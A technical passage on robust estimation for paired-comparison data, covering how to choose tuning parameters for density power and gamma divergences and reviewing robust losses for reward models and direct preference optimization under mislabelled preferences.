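Loh (2015), in *Statistical consistency and asymptotic normality for high-dimensional robust M-estimators*, requires good curvature only near the target. Loh first fits a convex robust loss, such as Huber's, and starts the non-convex fit from the result. If this start is close enough, every later step stays in the region of good curvature and the error shrinks geometrically. Loh proves this for linear regression. For comparisons, the repaired cap from the section on bounded pull would be a natural convex first fit, since it is consistent on clean data. But in the 250-game example, with c = 0.5, it gives a starting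 value of 4.09, from which the non-convex fit again reaches the wrong solution at 5.13.

### Software

No widely used package seems to fit density power or gamma scores to comparisons directly. Chi and Scott published C and R code for squared error with an elastic-net penalty, which accepts comparisons coded as for logistic regression. Their model includes an intercept, which one should fix at zero so that the order in which the items are listed doesn't affect the estimates. The R package robustbase fits Cantoni and Ronchetti's estimator to data in the same format. For the divergences, one can run a Bradley–Terry program that accepts fractional counts inside a short loop that updates the weights.

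## Choosing the tuning parameter and its cost on clean data

Every robust estimator described so far has a setting that the analyst must choose, such as α, γ, the cap c or the trimmed share. Stronger settings usually remove more of the bias from improbable errors, but they make the scores less precise when the data are clean. For the consistent estimators, the analyst can calculate this loss of precision from the schedule of comparisons and a rough idea of the scores.

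### The efficiency formula

Suppose only one item's score θ is unknown. A consistent estimator solves

Σ w(y − p) = 0,

where y is 1 if the item wins and 0 if it loses, p is its fitted probability of winning, and w is the weight of the pairing. Write v for p(1 − p), the variance of y. Near the true score, raising θ by a small amount lowers the sum by about Σwv times that amount. The weights change too, but each change multiplies a y − p, which averages zero. The error in the estimate is therefore about Σw(y − p)/Σwv, and its variance is

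Σw²v / (Σwv)².

Maximum likelihood has w = 1 everywhere and a variance of 1/Σv. Dividing one variance by the other gives

efficiency = (Σwv)² / (Σw²v · Σv).

With several unknown scores, the same steps give the covariance matrix Ψ⁻¹ΩΨ⁻¹, where Ψ = Σwv xxᵀ and Ω = Σw²v xxᵀ. Ghosh and Basu derive this matrix for the density power divergence.

The formula can be rewritten as 1/(1 + C²), where C is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean, with each comparison counted in proportion to its information v. An estimator therefore loses efficiency only if its weights differ between pairings. If all the items are evenly matched, every α and γ gives an efficiency of 1, but the estimates equal those of maximum likelihood, so they give no protection.

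This means that robust estimation loses less efficiency for comparisons than for measurements. For the mean of a normal distribution, Roy and colleagues list efficiencies of 83.8% at α = 0.5 and 65% at α = 1. Some loss is unavoidable there because a genuine measurement far from the centre gets less weight than one near it, whereas both possible results of a comparison get the same weight.

For the running example, the table sets the efficiency on clean data beside the estimates after fifteen flips.

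| Setting | Efficiency | Estimate, flips in lopsided games | Estimate, flips in even games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 1 | −0.51 | −0.51 |
| α = 0.1 | 0.99 | −0.44 | −0.52 |
| α = 0.25 | 0.98 | −0.35 | −0.53 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.94 | −0.23 | −0.55 |
| α = 1 | 0.90 | −0.12 | −0.57 |
| γ = 0.5 | 0.92 | −0.19 | −0.56 |
| γ = 1 | 0.87 | −0.05 | −0.59 |
| Lopsided games ignored | 0.85 | 0.00 | −0.62 |

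The standard error on clean data rises from 0.184 under maximum likelihood to 0.198 at γ = 1, a small increase compared with a bias of half a point. By a first-order calculation, about two flips among the lopsided games are enough to give α = 1 or γ = 1 a smaller mean squared error than maximum likelihood. With ten times as many games, six or seven flips in 2,000 are enough, because only the variance shrinks with more data. The robust settings are not worthwhile if the flips are in the even games, however many there are.

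The efficiency lost on clean data also depends heavily on the schedule. If the item plays 20 even games and 180 lopsided ones instead of 100 of each, the efficiency falls to 0.79 at α = 0.5, 0.61 at α = 1 and 0.47 at γ = 1. It therefore makes sense to run the formula on the actual schedule before choosing the tuning parameter.

### Minimising the estimated error

Warwick and Jones proposed in 2005 to choose the α with the smallest estimated mean squared error. This error is the squared bias plus the variance. The variance formula above supplies the second part, but the bias depends on the unknown true scores, so the rule replaces them with a pilot, a preliminary robust estimate:

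estimated error(α) = ‖θ̂_α − θ̂_pilot‖² + estimated total variance of θ̂_α.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Fit the pilot, usually with a moderate or large α.
2. Fit the scores for every α on a grid, for example from 0 to 1.
3. Compute the estimated error for each α.
4. Keep the α with the smallest value.

Basak, Basu and Jones (2021) added a loop that uses the chosen estimate as the new pilot and repeats the search until α stops changing. For a divergence with two tuning parameters, Roy and colleagues search in two stages. They first choose an ordinary α, then use the estimate at that α as the pilot for the second stage.

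These rules work for binary data. They need only an estimate and its variance, so one can also use them to choose γ or the repaired cap. Pyne and colleagues point out that one can't estimate an outcome's variance from that outcome alone, so they use the variance implied by the fitted probabilities. For Bradley–Terry scores, the distance from the pilot and the total variance both depend on which item's score is fixed at zero. Shifting every set of scores to have mean zero avoids this.

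The chosen α depends heavily on the pilot. Ghosh and Basu report it for several pilots, and the table shows three of their logistic regressions.

| Data | Pilot 0 | Pilot 0.1 | Pilot 0.3 | Pilot 0.5 | Pilot 0.7 | Pilot 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Leukaemia, outlier removed | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Damaged carrots | 0 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.7 | 0.95 |

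The leukaemia data describe the survival of 33 patients, one of whom lived long despite a very high white blood cell count. The coefficient for that count is −0.32 under maximum likelihood and about −2.0 at α = 0.3 and above. Without that patient, the maximum-likelihood estimate is −2.36. The rule works well here, since every pilot value of 0.3 or more leads to α = 0.3 with the outlier included and to a smaller α with it removed. For the carrot data, which record insect damage at different insecticide doses, the rule gives an α close to the pilot value.

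Ghosh and Basu recommend a pilot of 0.5. *Power divergence approach for one-shot device testing under competing risks* (2020) also finds that a moderate pilot works best, and that the chosen parameter rises with contamination. A pilot of 0 is useless because maximum likelihood then has zero estimated bias and usually the smallest variance. It gave α = 0 in all nine of Ghosh and Basu's analyses.

In the running example, as with the carrots, the chosen α depends on the pilot. With fifteen flips in the lopsided games, a pilot of 1 leads to an α of about 0.9, a pilot of 0.5 to about 0.48, and a pilot of 0 to 0. Moving α away from the pilot changes the score quickly but reduces the variance only a little, so the minimum stays close to the pilot.

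Repeating the search makes this worse. The squared distance and its slope are both zero at the pilot's own α, so the search can settle between the ends of the grid only at an α where a small change leaves the estimated variance unchanged. In the running example, this variance rises steadily from α = 0 to α = 1. On a fine enough grid, each round therefore chooses a slightly smaller α, and the search moves back towards maximum likelihood, the most biased estimate in the family. With a pilot of 0.5 and grid steps of 0.1, the search stays at 0.5 only because the grid is too coarse.

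With normal data, outliers inflate the spread fitted by maximum likelihood, and with it the estimated variance, so the repeated search can stop at a positive α. The Bradley–Terry model has no separate spread parameter, so the search's success with normal data is weak support for using it on comparisons.

### Disagreement that chance can explain

The squared distance from the pilot includes sampling noise as well as bias. On clean data, the difference between a robust estimate and the maximum-likelihood estimate is, in large samples, uncorrelated with the maximum-likelihood estimate, so the variance of this difference is the robust variance minus the maximum-likelihood variance. The estimated error is therefore the same on average at α = 0 as at the pilot's α, even though α = 0 is the better choice. As a result, the rule tends to select more robustness than clean data require.

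The same fact provides a useful check, which econometricians call a Hausman test. The test statistic is the difference between the two estimates divided by the square root of the difference between their variances. In the running example with clean data, the difference between the scores at α = 0 and α = 1 should have a standard deviation of about 0.06. With fifteen flips in the lopsided games, the difference is 0.39, or six standard deviations. If the flips are in the even games instead, it is 0.06, or about one standard deviation. The check therefore detects only the errors that the estimator can reduce.

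### A rule without a pilot

Sugasawa and Yonekura (2021), in *On Selection Criteria for the Tuning Parameter in Robust Divergence*, avoid a pilot estimate by treating each value of the tuning parameter as a different statistical model. If D(y) is minus the robust loss of observation y, then exp(D(y)) acts as a probability density that may not integrate to 1. For a bounded loss on an unbounded scale, it can't be normalized, because exp(D(y)) doesn't approach zero for distant observations. We therefore can't compare the models using ordinary likelihoods.

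The Hyvärinen score can, because it uses only derivatives with respect to the observation, and a constant factor drops out of those. With D evaluated at the fitted parameters, the rule chooses the setting that minimises

(1/n) Σ [2D″(yᵢ) + D′(yᵢ)²].

The rule needs neither a pilot estimate nor a variance formula, but it uses derivatives with respect to the data, which don't exist when a result is either a win or a loss. Sugasawa and Yonekura suggest replacing derivatives with finite differences for discrete data but leave this to future work, so the rule isn't ready for comparisons. It is also less necessary for them, because with two possible results, one can make the probabilities add up to 1 by dividing by the sum of two terms.

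### Simulation evidence

Sugasawa and Yonekura tested their rule on normal data in which up to 15% of the values were shifted by seven standard deviations. They compared it with the original and repeated Warwick–Jones rules, both with a pilot of 0.5. On clean data, the average chosen parameter was 0.09 for their rule, 0.21 for the original and 0.16 for the repeated one. With 15% outliers, the averages were 0.25, 0.30 and 0.29, respectively.

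The estimates themselves hardly differed between the three rules. With 15% outliers, the root mean squared error of the mean was 11.4 for all three, in the paper's units. Fixing the value somewhat too high raised the error only slightly, to 11.5 at 0.3 and 11.8 at 0.5, but fixing it too low, at 0.1, raised the error to 82.6. On clean data, every method's error was between 10.2 and 11.0.

Results are similar for Simon Newcomb's 66 measurements of the speed of light, which include two outliers. Sugasawa and Yonekura's rule gives a tuning parameter of 0.09, and they report 0.23 for the repeated rule. Roy and colleagues obtain 0.3 from an estimated-error rule. The fitted curves at 0.09 and 0.23 are almost identical.

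The closest test to comparison data is in Kalogridis (2023), *Robust and Adaptive Functional Logistic Regression*, where the outcomes are binary and each predictor is a whole curve, such as a measurement over time. Kalogridis used the repeated rule with a pilot of α = 2 and searched between 0 and 2. Each of the 1,000 simulated datasets had 400 observations. To contaminate the data, he multiplied some predictor curves by five and flipped their outcomes. The table gives the median squared error for the simplest of his three coefficient functions.

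| Share contaminated | Chosen α | Maximum likelihood | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.389 | 0.385 | 0.482 | 0.401 |
| 1% | 0.504 | 2.398 | 0.726 | 0.506 |
| 2% | 0.714 | 8.654 | 1.263 | 0.723 |
| 5% | 2.313 | 6.670 | 5.327 | 2.322 |

According to Kalogridis, choosing α from the data gives high efficiency on clean data and strong resistance to outliers. The advantage over maximum likelihood is large, but the results provide little evidence about the value of choosing α, because the chosen α was at most 3% better than a fixed α = 2. It had a larger advantage over α = 1, but the divergence can't explain this, since α = 1 and α = 2 are equivalent for binary outcomes. The difference must come from the smoothing penalty, which he selected separately for each α, or from the algorithm's starting point.

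These outliers were also high-leverage points, which plain Bradley–Terry data lack, so the gains should be smaller on such data. No one seems to have tested these selection rules on Bradley–Terry scores in a simulation.

### The cap and the trimmed share

The usual practice in robust statistics is to choose an acceptable efficiency and solve for the tuning parameter, as Victoria-Feser did when she tuned her three estimators to 0.85. This is hardly necessary for the repaired cap, because its weights always lie between c and 1, which keeps the efficiency at or above 4c/(1 + c)² for any schedule. At c = 0.5, the lowest useful value, this bound is 8/9, so the variance of any estimated score difference rises by at most 12.5%. An analyst who wants a convex loss can therefore use c = 0.5 without further tuning. The density power and gamma weights have no such guarantee because they can fall to zero.

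Symmetric trimming gives each game a weight of 0 or 1, so the efficiency formula reduces to the share of the information kept, which is Σv over the kept games divided by Σv over all games. The analyst can therefore choose the trimming limit by deciding how much information to give up.

Ordinary trimming is harder to tune because it isn't consistent, which makes an efficiency target of little use, and because trimming more than the true number of errors overcorrects. One approach is to trim only the surplus of upsets over the number the model predicts. In the running example, the maximum-likelihood fit predicts 7.6 losses to the weak opponent, but the record has 20, so one trims 12. The new fit predicts 5.4 losses, which raises the surplus to about 15. After trimming 15 in total, the fit predicts 4.9 losses and the surplus is still about 15, so the procedure stops, with a score of −0.03. On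 the clean record of 95 wins, it trims nothing.

Even on clean data, upsets exceed their expected number about half the time, so removing every small surplus would widen the score gaps. It is safer to trim only if the surplus is well beyond chance, say more than two standard deviations, which is about four games here. This remedy is untested beyond the example, and it can't detect flipped results in close pairings.

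### Cross-validation on contaminated data

Cross-validation fits a model to part of the data and tests it on the rest. It is the standard way to choose a setting in machine learning, but Sugasawa and Yonekura note that it isn't straightforward when the data are contaminated. This is because the test data contain the same errors.

In the running example, suppose the test games have the same proportions of recorded wins as the training games. The average log loss is 0.651 at the maximum-likelihood score of −0.51, 0.663 at the α = 1 score of −0.12 and 0.671 at the true score of 0. Ranking the three scores by test loss therefore puts them in reverse order of accuracy. With unlimited data, maximum likelihood always has the lowest test loss, because it minimises log loss on the contaminated distribution.

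Changing the test loss only changes which estimator does best. Squared error on the probabilities, for example, favours α = 1. Classification accuracy can't distinguish scores of −0.51 and −0.12, because every score between −3 and 0 predicts that the player loses to the equal opponent and beats the weak one.

Verified results, such as a random sample of comparisons checked by several careful judges, would solve the problem, but a single item needs many of them. On clean test games in the same schedule, the true score's log loss is lower than that of −0.51 by an average of only 0.019 per game, and it takes about 400 games for that difference to reach twice its standard error. Anyone with 400 verified games for this item could fit its score to those games instead. Verification makes more sense in a large dataset, where a single α or γ applies to thousands of items. There, a verified sample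 too small to score each item can still show which setting predicts best overall.

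## Robust losses for reward models

The estimators so far give each item its own score. A reward model instead computes scores with a neural network, usually a language model with a small added layer that turns its internal representation of a text into a single number. Call this number r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x. If annotators chose answer a over answer b, the loss is

−log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)).

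*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows that the reward-model loss is the Bradley–Terry log loss with a computed margin, so each comparison still has a pull of 1 − q. Developers then train a language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, so errors in the scores affect the language model's behaviour.

### What a neural network changes

As in the earlier one-feature example, a single comparison can have unbounded leverage on a neural reward model, so one flipped label on an unusual pair can distort the scores of unrelated answers. Preference datasets also rarely compare the same two answers more than once. Under a plain Bradley–Terry model, most of these datasets would split into unconnected pairs with one result each, and every fitted gap would be infinite. Only the network's shared parameters link the pairs. This rules out trimming whole pairings.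 It also means that a wrong label stands out only if the network has learned from other pairs what the label should be.

A large network can also memorise wrong labels. If it can score every recorded winner above the loser, scaling up all its scores brings the log loss close to zero. The same is true of squared error and most bounded losses, so the best fit under any of them reproduces every wrong label. A bounded loss can still help because training may never reach that fit. When the network gives a wrong label a probability q of 0.05, the gradient of the log loss with respect to the score difference has size 0.95, compared with about 0.05 for the loss 1 − q. Lambert notes that developers usually train reward models for only one epoch, or pass through the data, to avoid overfitting.

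The number of wrong labels is hard to estimate. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran an error-detection program on five public datasets. It flagged between 1.4% and 6.1% of the labels in three of them, but 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. The two high figures probably overstate the errors. Pan and colleagues label answers one at a time, so a good answer that lost to a better one can look mislabelled.

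Labels can also disagree with the true order without being contaminated, and disagreements that occur at the rates the Bradley–Terry model predicts average out with more data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels from the Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% differed from the noiseless labels. The relation between dataset size and performance kept the same form, although the fit was slightly less tight.

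### R3M: a penalised shift for each comparison

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) proposed a method called R3M in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*. It gives each comparison its own shift δᵢ and minimises

−(1/n) Σ log σ(mᵢ + δᵢ) + λ Σ |δᵢ|

over the reward model and the shifts together. During training, R3M first sets the shift of each sampled comparison to

δᵢ = max{log(1/λ − 1) − mᵢ, 0},

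and then updates the network by a gradient step with this shift held fixed. The formula gives the best shift exactly, so the extra computation is negligible. It treats λ as the price of a shift relative to one comparison's loss, which is n times the λ in the averaged objective. With this per-comparison λ, R3M is the same as capping the pull at λ, as shown earlier for logistic regression.

The method comes with a theorem for a finite set of d prompt–answer combinations. Suppose s of the n comparisons have nonzero true shifts, and both the shifts and the rewards are bounded. With λ = 1/n in the averaged objective, the mean squared error of the fitted margins is, with high probability, at most

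(4/k²)(4s/n + C₀d/n),

where C₀ is a constant and k ≤ 1/4 depends on the bounds. Maximum likelihood on clean data has an error of order d/n, so Bukharin and colleagues conclude that up to about d corrupted comparisons do not worsen the rate.

However, the theorem gives no reason to prefer R3M to maximum likelihood. A λ of 1/n in the averaged objective corresponds to a cap of 1, which the pull never reaches, so every fitted shift is zero and R3M reduces to maximum likelihood under the same bound on the rewards. The theorem's constants are also large. If 1% of the comparisons are corrupted, the first term alone allows a mean squared error of at least 2.56, or a typical margin error of 1.6.

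The experiments therefore matter more. Bukharin and colleagues trained simulated robots on three tasks, using preference labels computed from the true reward. In one test, they flipped the labels of the 4, 8 or 16 pairs with the largest true reward differences in each batch of 64. The table gives the average return as a share of the return from training on the true reward, with the log loss first and R3M second.

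| Task | 6.25% flipped | 12.5% flipped | 25% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.94, 0.90 | 0.84, 0.87 | 0.09, 0.21 |
| Ant | 0.88, 0.92 | 0.75, 0.82 | 0.21, 0.26 |
| Hopper | 0.19, 0.29 | 0.15, 0.19 | 0.08, 0.16 |

R3M did better in eight of the nine cases, but the results varied widely across the ten random seeds, and neither method worked well with 25% of the labels flipped. This fits the theory, because a cap limits the influence of a very improbable label but doesn't shrink it toward zero.

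In a second test, the researchers drew labels from the Bradley–Terry model with all reward differences divided by 1, 2 or 3. When the divisor was 2, R3M raised the return from 0.67 to 0.85 on Ant and from 0.41 to 0.65 on Hopper. Removing outliers can't explain these gains, since these labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with smaller score gaps. Tuning may explain part of them, because they chose settings by the resulting policy's performance, and R3M had nine values of λ to try in addition to the settings it shared with the log loss.

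The chosen λ was 0.1 in both of those cases, and below 0.5 in 15 of the 27 robot experiments. At λ = 0.1, every comparison with a margin below 2.2 has the same pull, including those the model already predicts correctly, so R3M is quite different from a cap on surprising results. At this λ, a network that can set a pair's gap freely fits a 60–40 preference as 93–7.

For language models, Bukharin and colleagues added the shifts to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. They used Llama-2 7B, and Claude 3 Sonnet compared its answers to 800 prompts with those of the model before preference training. R3M raised the win rate from 59.9% to 64.1% on dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% on summarisation. Each gain is a little under two standard errors if the two sets of judgements are independent. On summarisation, filtering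 the data with a first DPO model and then training again reached 62.6%, but took twice as much training.

R3M's "sparsity rate", apparently the share of pairs with a nonzero shift, was 1.2% for dialogue and 10.8% for summarisation. Bukharin and colleagues take this as evidence of wrong labels, and Claude 3 did agree less often with the labels of shifted pairs. But these shares depend on λ and are not estimates of the error rate, as with the shifts in logistic regression.

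### Symmetric losses

Suppose annotators flip every result with the same probability ε, which is below one half. If the correct label gives a margin of m, the expected loss is

(1 − ε)ℓ(m) + εℓ(−m).

A loss is symmetric if ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) equals a constant K for every m. Replacing ℓ(−m) with K − ℓ(m) turns the expected loss into

(1 − 2ε)ℓ(m) + εK.

A loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) is the same for every margin m, the difference in reward between the preferred and rejected responses. If labels are flipped at random at a constant rate below one half, the expected value of a symmetric loss is only rescaled and shifted by a constant, so reward models rank in the same order as on clean data. The log loss isn't symmetric, since the sum is 1.39 at m = 0 and 3.10 at m = 3. With this loss, flips penalise large margins and shrink the fitted gaps between rewards.

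Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply this result to reward models in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*. They study three symmetric losses:

- the sigmoid loss, 1 − q,
- the ramp loss, which falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 as the margin rises from −1 to 1, and
- the unhinged loss, 1 − m.

R3M with a small λ is closely related to symmetric losses, because at λ = 0.1 its loss is linear, and therefore symmetric, for margins between −2.2 and 2.2.

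With unlimited data on every pair, minimising the sigmoid loss ranks the answers correctly, even if results are flipped at a uniform rate. Minimising the log loss can rank them incorrectly under the same conditions. For example, suppose A's true score is 3.2 above B's, D's is 1.5 above B's, and C's is 1.5 above D's, so C is 3 above B and 0.2 below A. If nearly all comparisons are A–B, C–D and D–B, and 10% of the results are flipped, the log loss puts A only 1.89 above B but C 2.24 above B, and so ranks C above A.

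Minimizing a symmetric loss does not recover the preference probability. If annotators prefer a to b with probability p and the model assigns that preference probability s, the expected sigmoid loss on clean data is p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s. This falls as s rises whenever p exceeds one half, so the best s is 1 for a 51–49 preference as well as for a 99–1 preference. The sigmoid loss is the density power loss at α = 1 without the correction for overconfidence. In the running example, the item's 50–50 record against the equal opponent has no effect on this loss, and the item's score goes to infinity with or without the flips.

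Nishimori and colleagues argue that a reward model r only needs to put answers in the right order to be good enough for training a language model. The standard training objective rewards high scores but penalises departures from a reference model. Its solution multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(r/β), up to a constant, where β sets the strength of the penalty. If r has the right order, better answers gain probability relative to worse ones, so the average true reward rises above the reference model's. The size of this improvement isn't guaranteed, because it depends on the gaps between scores, which a symmetric loss doesn't estimate.

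They also claim that the theory covers one-sided errors, such as those of an annotator who favours GPT-4's answers over GPT-3's. Their proof replaces the two flip rates with their average. This works if the bias is towards whichever answer comes first and the order is random, but not if the bias depends on the answers themselves. Suppose GPT-3's answer should win 60% of the time, always appears second, and has 40% of its wins flipped, while GPT-4's wins are never flipped. GPT-4 then wins 64% of the recorded comparisons, and any reasonable loss ranks its answer higher. The average flip rate is 24%, and flipping both models' wins at that rate would leave GPT-4 with 45%.

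### How symmetric losses perform

Nishimori and colleagues tested the losses on pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST. They used the digit as the true reward and generated labels from the Bradley–Terry model before any flips. They trained a small network on 10,000 pairs for 100 epochs. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the network scored the larger digit higher, averaged over five seeds.

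| Labels flipped | Log loss | Hinge | Unhinged | Ramp | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8 | 89.4 | 77.7 | 92.2 | 91.2 |
| 10% | 80.8 | 81.2 | 76.9 | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| 20% | 73.9 | 74.5 | 74.0 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| 30% | 66.2 | 66.5 | 70.0 | 82.2 | 80.9 |
| 40% | 58.3 | 57.6 | 61.6 | 70.8 | 68.8 |

The theorem about expected losses explains little of the large advantage of the ramp and sigmoid losses. With the digit in each image known and only ten scores to estimate, maximum likelihood would put about 97% of the pairs in the right order even with 40% of the labels flipped. The network's much lower accuracy with the log loss therefore comes mostly from memorising labels over 100 epochs. The unhinged loss, which is also symmetric, did worse than the log loss with 0% and 10% flips. Its gradient with respect to the score difference is the same size for every pair, so it doesn't shrink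 when the network confidently contradicts a label.

In their language-model experiments, Nishimori and colleagues used DPO with a symmetric loss in place of the log loss. They trained Llama-3.2 3B-Instruct for one epoch on 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the model's answers were more helpful than reference answers. The table gives the win rates as percentages.

| Data and loss | No flips | 20% | 30% | 40% |
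|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH, log loss | 84.5 | 81.8 | 81.5 | 79.6 |
| Anthropic HH, ramp | 85.5 | 85.1 | 82.4 | 79.7 |
| Anthropic HH, sigmoid | 85.8 | 84.4 | 83.9 | 82.1 |
| UltraFeedback, log loss | 60.3 | 58.3 | 57.0 | 55.5 |
| UltraFeedback, ramp | 61.2 | 62.1 | 60.6 | 59.5 |
| UltraFeedback, sigmoid | 63.3 | 63.5 | 62.8 | 60.7 |

The differences are much smaller than on MNIST, as expected after a single epoch. With 40% flips, the sigmoid loss leads the log loss by 2.5 points on Anthropic HH and 5.2 on UltraFeedback, but about half of each lead is present without added flips. That half could reflect resistance to errors in the original labels or some other effect of changing the loss. Each average is over ten seeds that varied only the generated answers, so the reported spread excludes differences between training runs.

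### Filtering by loss

Before these losses were proposed, researchers had tried a form of trimming in preference-based reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a task from judgements on pairs of short behaviour clips. For example, *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) keeps comparisons whose log loss is below a lower threshold, reverses the labels of those above an upper threshold, and leaves out the rest.

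The lower threshold comes from a simple argument. If the log loss of every correct label is at most ρ, the model gives each correct label a probability of at least e^(−ρ). A flipped label then has a probability of at most 1 − e^(−ρ), and its loss is at least

−log(1 − e^(−ρ)) ≈ −log ρ + ρ/2.

At ρ = 0.1, this is 2.35. RIME estimates ρ as the largest loss among the comparisons it trusted in the previous update. Because the agent's behaviour keeps changing and new kinds of clips can have high losses at first, RIME also adds a margin, which shrinks during training.

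The argument for separating right labels from wrong ones holds only if ρ is below log 2, which means the model must give every correct label a probability above one half. A genuine preference for the clip with the lower score breaks this condition. No such preferences arose in the experiments, where a program always labelled the clip with the higher true reward as preferred, then flipped labels at random. Cheng and colleagues report that RIME outperformed earlier methods on six simulated robot tasks. Because early filtering mistakes can accumulate, they first train the reward model to predict a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, which gives the filter a better start than random parameters.

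*Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) tested whether low loss indicates quality in language data. A reward model trained on the half of the pairs with the lowest losses generalised better than one trained on the other half. However, low-loss pairs may just be easier, so the result doesn't show that the high-loss labels were wrong.

### Newer methods and an independent comparison

No one appears to have published a reward model trained with a density power or gamma-divergence loss. The gap matters because both losses give very improbable labels almost no weight, as the sigmoid loss does, while still recovering preference probabilities from clean data. Unlike a symmetric loss, they would fit the flattened probabilities that uniform flips produce.

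Pan and colleagues' method, SelectiveRM, is closer to trimming. It matches recorded labels to the model's predictions, and the penalty for each match combines the loss with the distance between the texts' embeddings, which are numerical summaries of their meaning. It matches only a chosen share of the data and leaves out the part with the highest penalties. If each label could be matched only to the prediction for its own text, this would be ordinary trimming. Because SelectiveRM also allows matches between similar texts, it can keep a label that agrees with the predictions for neighbouring texts.

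Pan and colleagues report that their method outperforms existing ones on several benchmarks. Their theorem bounds the clean loss only on the data the method keeps, and it requires a loss that satisfies the triangle inequality. Squared error and log loss, which they name as standard choices, don't satisfy it.

An independent comparison found no benefit from a symmetric loss. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) trained reward models on a vision language model's preferences between images, using either log loss or mean absolute error. For a win-or-loss label, mean absolute error on the probability is the symmetric sigmoid loss, up to a constant factor. Log loss and mean absolute error performed similarly on four simulated robot-arm tasks, and the researchers kept log loss. According to the paper, the vision language model's wrong labels were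 equally likely to favour either image, which should suit a symmetric loss.

### Errors that are not uniform

Most of these experiments flip labels at random, but annotators don't make mistakes that way. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes the same flip rate for every pair, whereas people are more likely to mislabel two similar answers than two very different ones. Cheng and colleagues defend random flips as a hard test, because earlier work compared four kinds of simulated annotator error and found random flips especially harmful.

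The kind of label error affects how much accuracy a reward model loses. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on graded preferences and measured its accuracy on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. Accuracy was 84.3% with the original labels, 82.9% with half of the grades shifted, and 75.7% with half of the labels replaced by arbitrary ones.

Symmetric losses can tolerate label errors even when they are concentrated in close pairs. If pair i has flip rate εᵢ, its expected loss becomes (1 − 2εᵢ)ℓ(mᵢ) plus a constant, so the pair gets less weight but still favours the correct order as long as εᵢ is below one half. A flexible model with enough data can therefore still learn the correct order, but a simpler model may not, because it must compromise between pairs and the errors have changed their weights.

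No choice of loss can correct errors that most annotators share. If 70% of them prefer the longer of two answers even when it is worse, the labels support the wrong order, and the shorter answer's wins look like the mistakes. SelectiveRM has the same problem, since similar texts will carry the same wrong labels.

*CleanRM* (2026) uses a small set of clean labels to estimate separate flip rates for each example. It then corrects the loss so that the average corrected loss over possible flips equals the clean loss. The theorem behind this correction assumes that the estimated rates are exact, which is hard to achieve when only a few labels are clean. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) benchmarked methods for cleaning preference data and found that their effectiveness varied across datasets and models. It judged the methods by the resulting language models because nobody knows which of the original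 labels are correct.

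## Robust losses for direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses the Bradley–Terry log loss with a different kind of margin. Wrong labels therefore distort DPO much as they distort ordinary Bradley–Terry scores, and one can compare the proposed remedies by how much influence they give each comparison.

### The implicit reward margin

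Written out in full, the solution of the standard training objective is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where π(y|x) is the trained model's probability of answer y to prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, set out the next step, which is to solve this equation for the reward:

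r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Computing Z(x) would require a sum over every possible answer. But Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. If the annotator chose a over b, the margin is

m = β log[π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)] − β log[π(b|x)/π_ref(b|x)].

This is the implicit reward margin. DPO minimises −log σ(m), so the pull is again 1 − q. This pull raises the log-probability of a and lowers that of b.

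Some variants use another divergence in place of the Kullback–Leibler divergence that ties the model to its reference. This changes how the margin depends on the model's probabilities, but the pull is still 1 − q, so the change is separate from robustness to wrong labels.

Training usually starts from the reference model, where every margin is 0 and every comparison has the same weight. A loss that downweights improbable labels therefore gives right and wrong labels equal weight at first.

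### Correcting for a known flip rate

Suppose annotators flip each label with probability ε. Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, gives the recorded label a weight of 1 − ε and the reversed label a weight of ε. Since −log σ(−m) = −log σ(m) + m, its loss is

−log σ(m) + εm, with pull 1 − q − ε.

The pull reaches zero at q = 1 − ε and is negative above that, so the loss discourages near-certain predictions.

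Chowdhury and colleagues point out that this loss is biased, and propose rDPO, which subtracts the reversed label's loss instead of adding it:

[−(1 − ε) log σ(m) + ε log σ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε) = −log σ(m) − εm/(1 − 2ε).

The noise-corrected DPO loss weights each comparison's gradient by 1 − q + ε/(1 − 2ε), where q is the model's probability for the observed label and ε is the probability that a label was flipped. Averaged over random flips, this loss equals the log loss on the correct label. It gives every label, including the wrong ones, more weight than the log loss does, so it relies on most labels being correct.

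If the true preference is 90–10 and annotators flip 10% of the labels, the recorded preference is 82–18. Plain DPO fits 82%. Conservative DPO moves this further towards 50% and fits 76%, while rDPO corrects for the flips and fits 90%.

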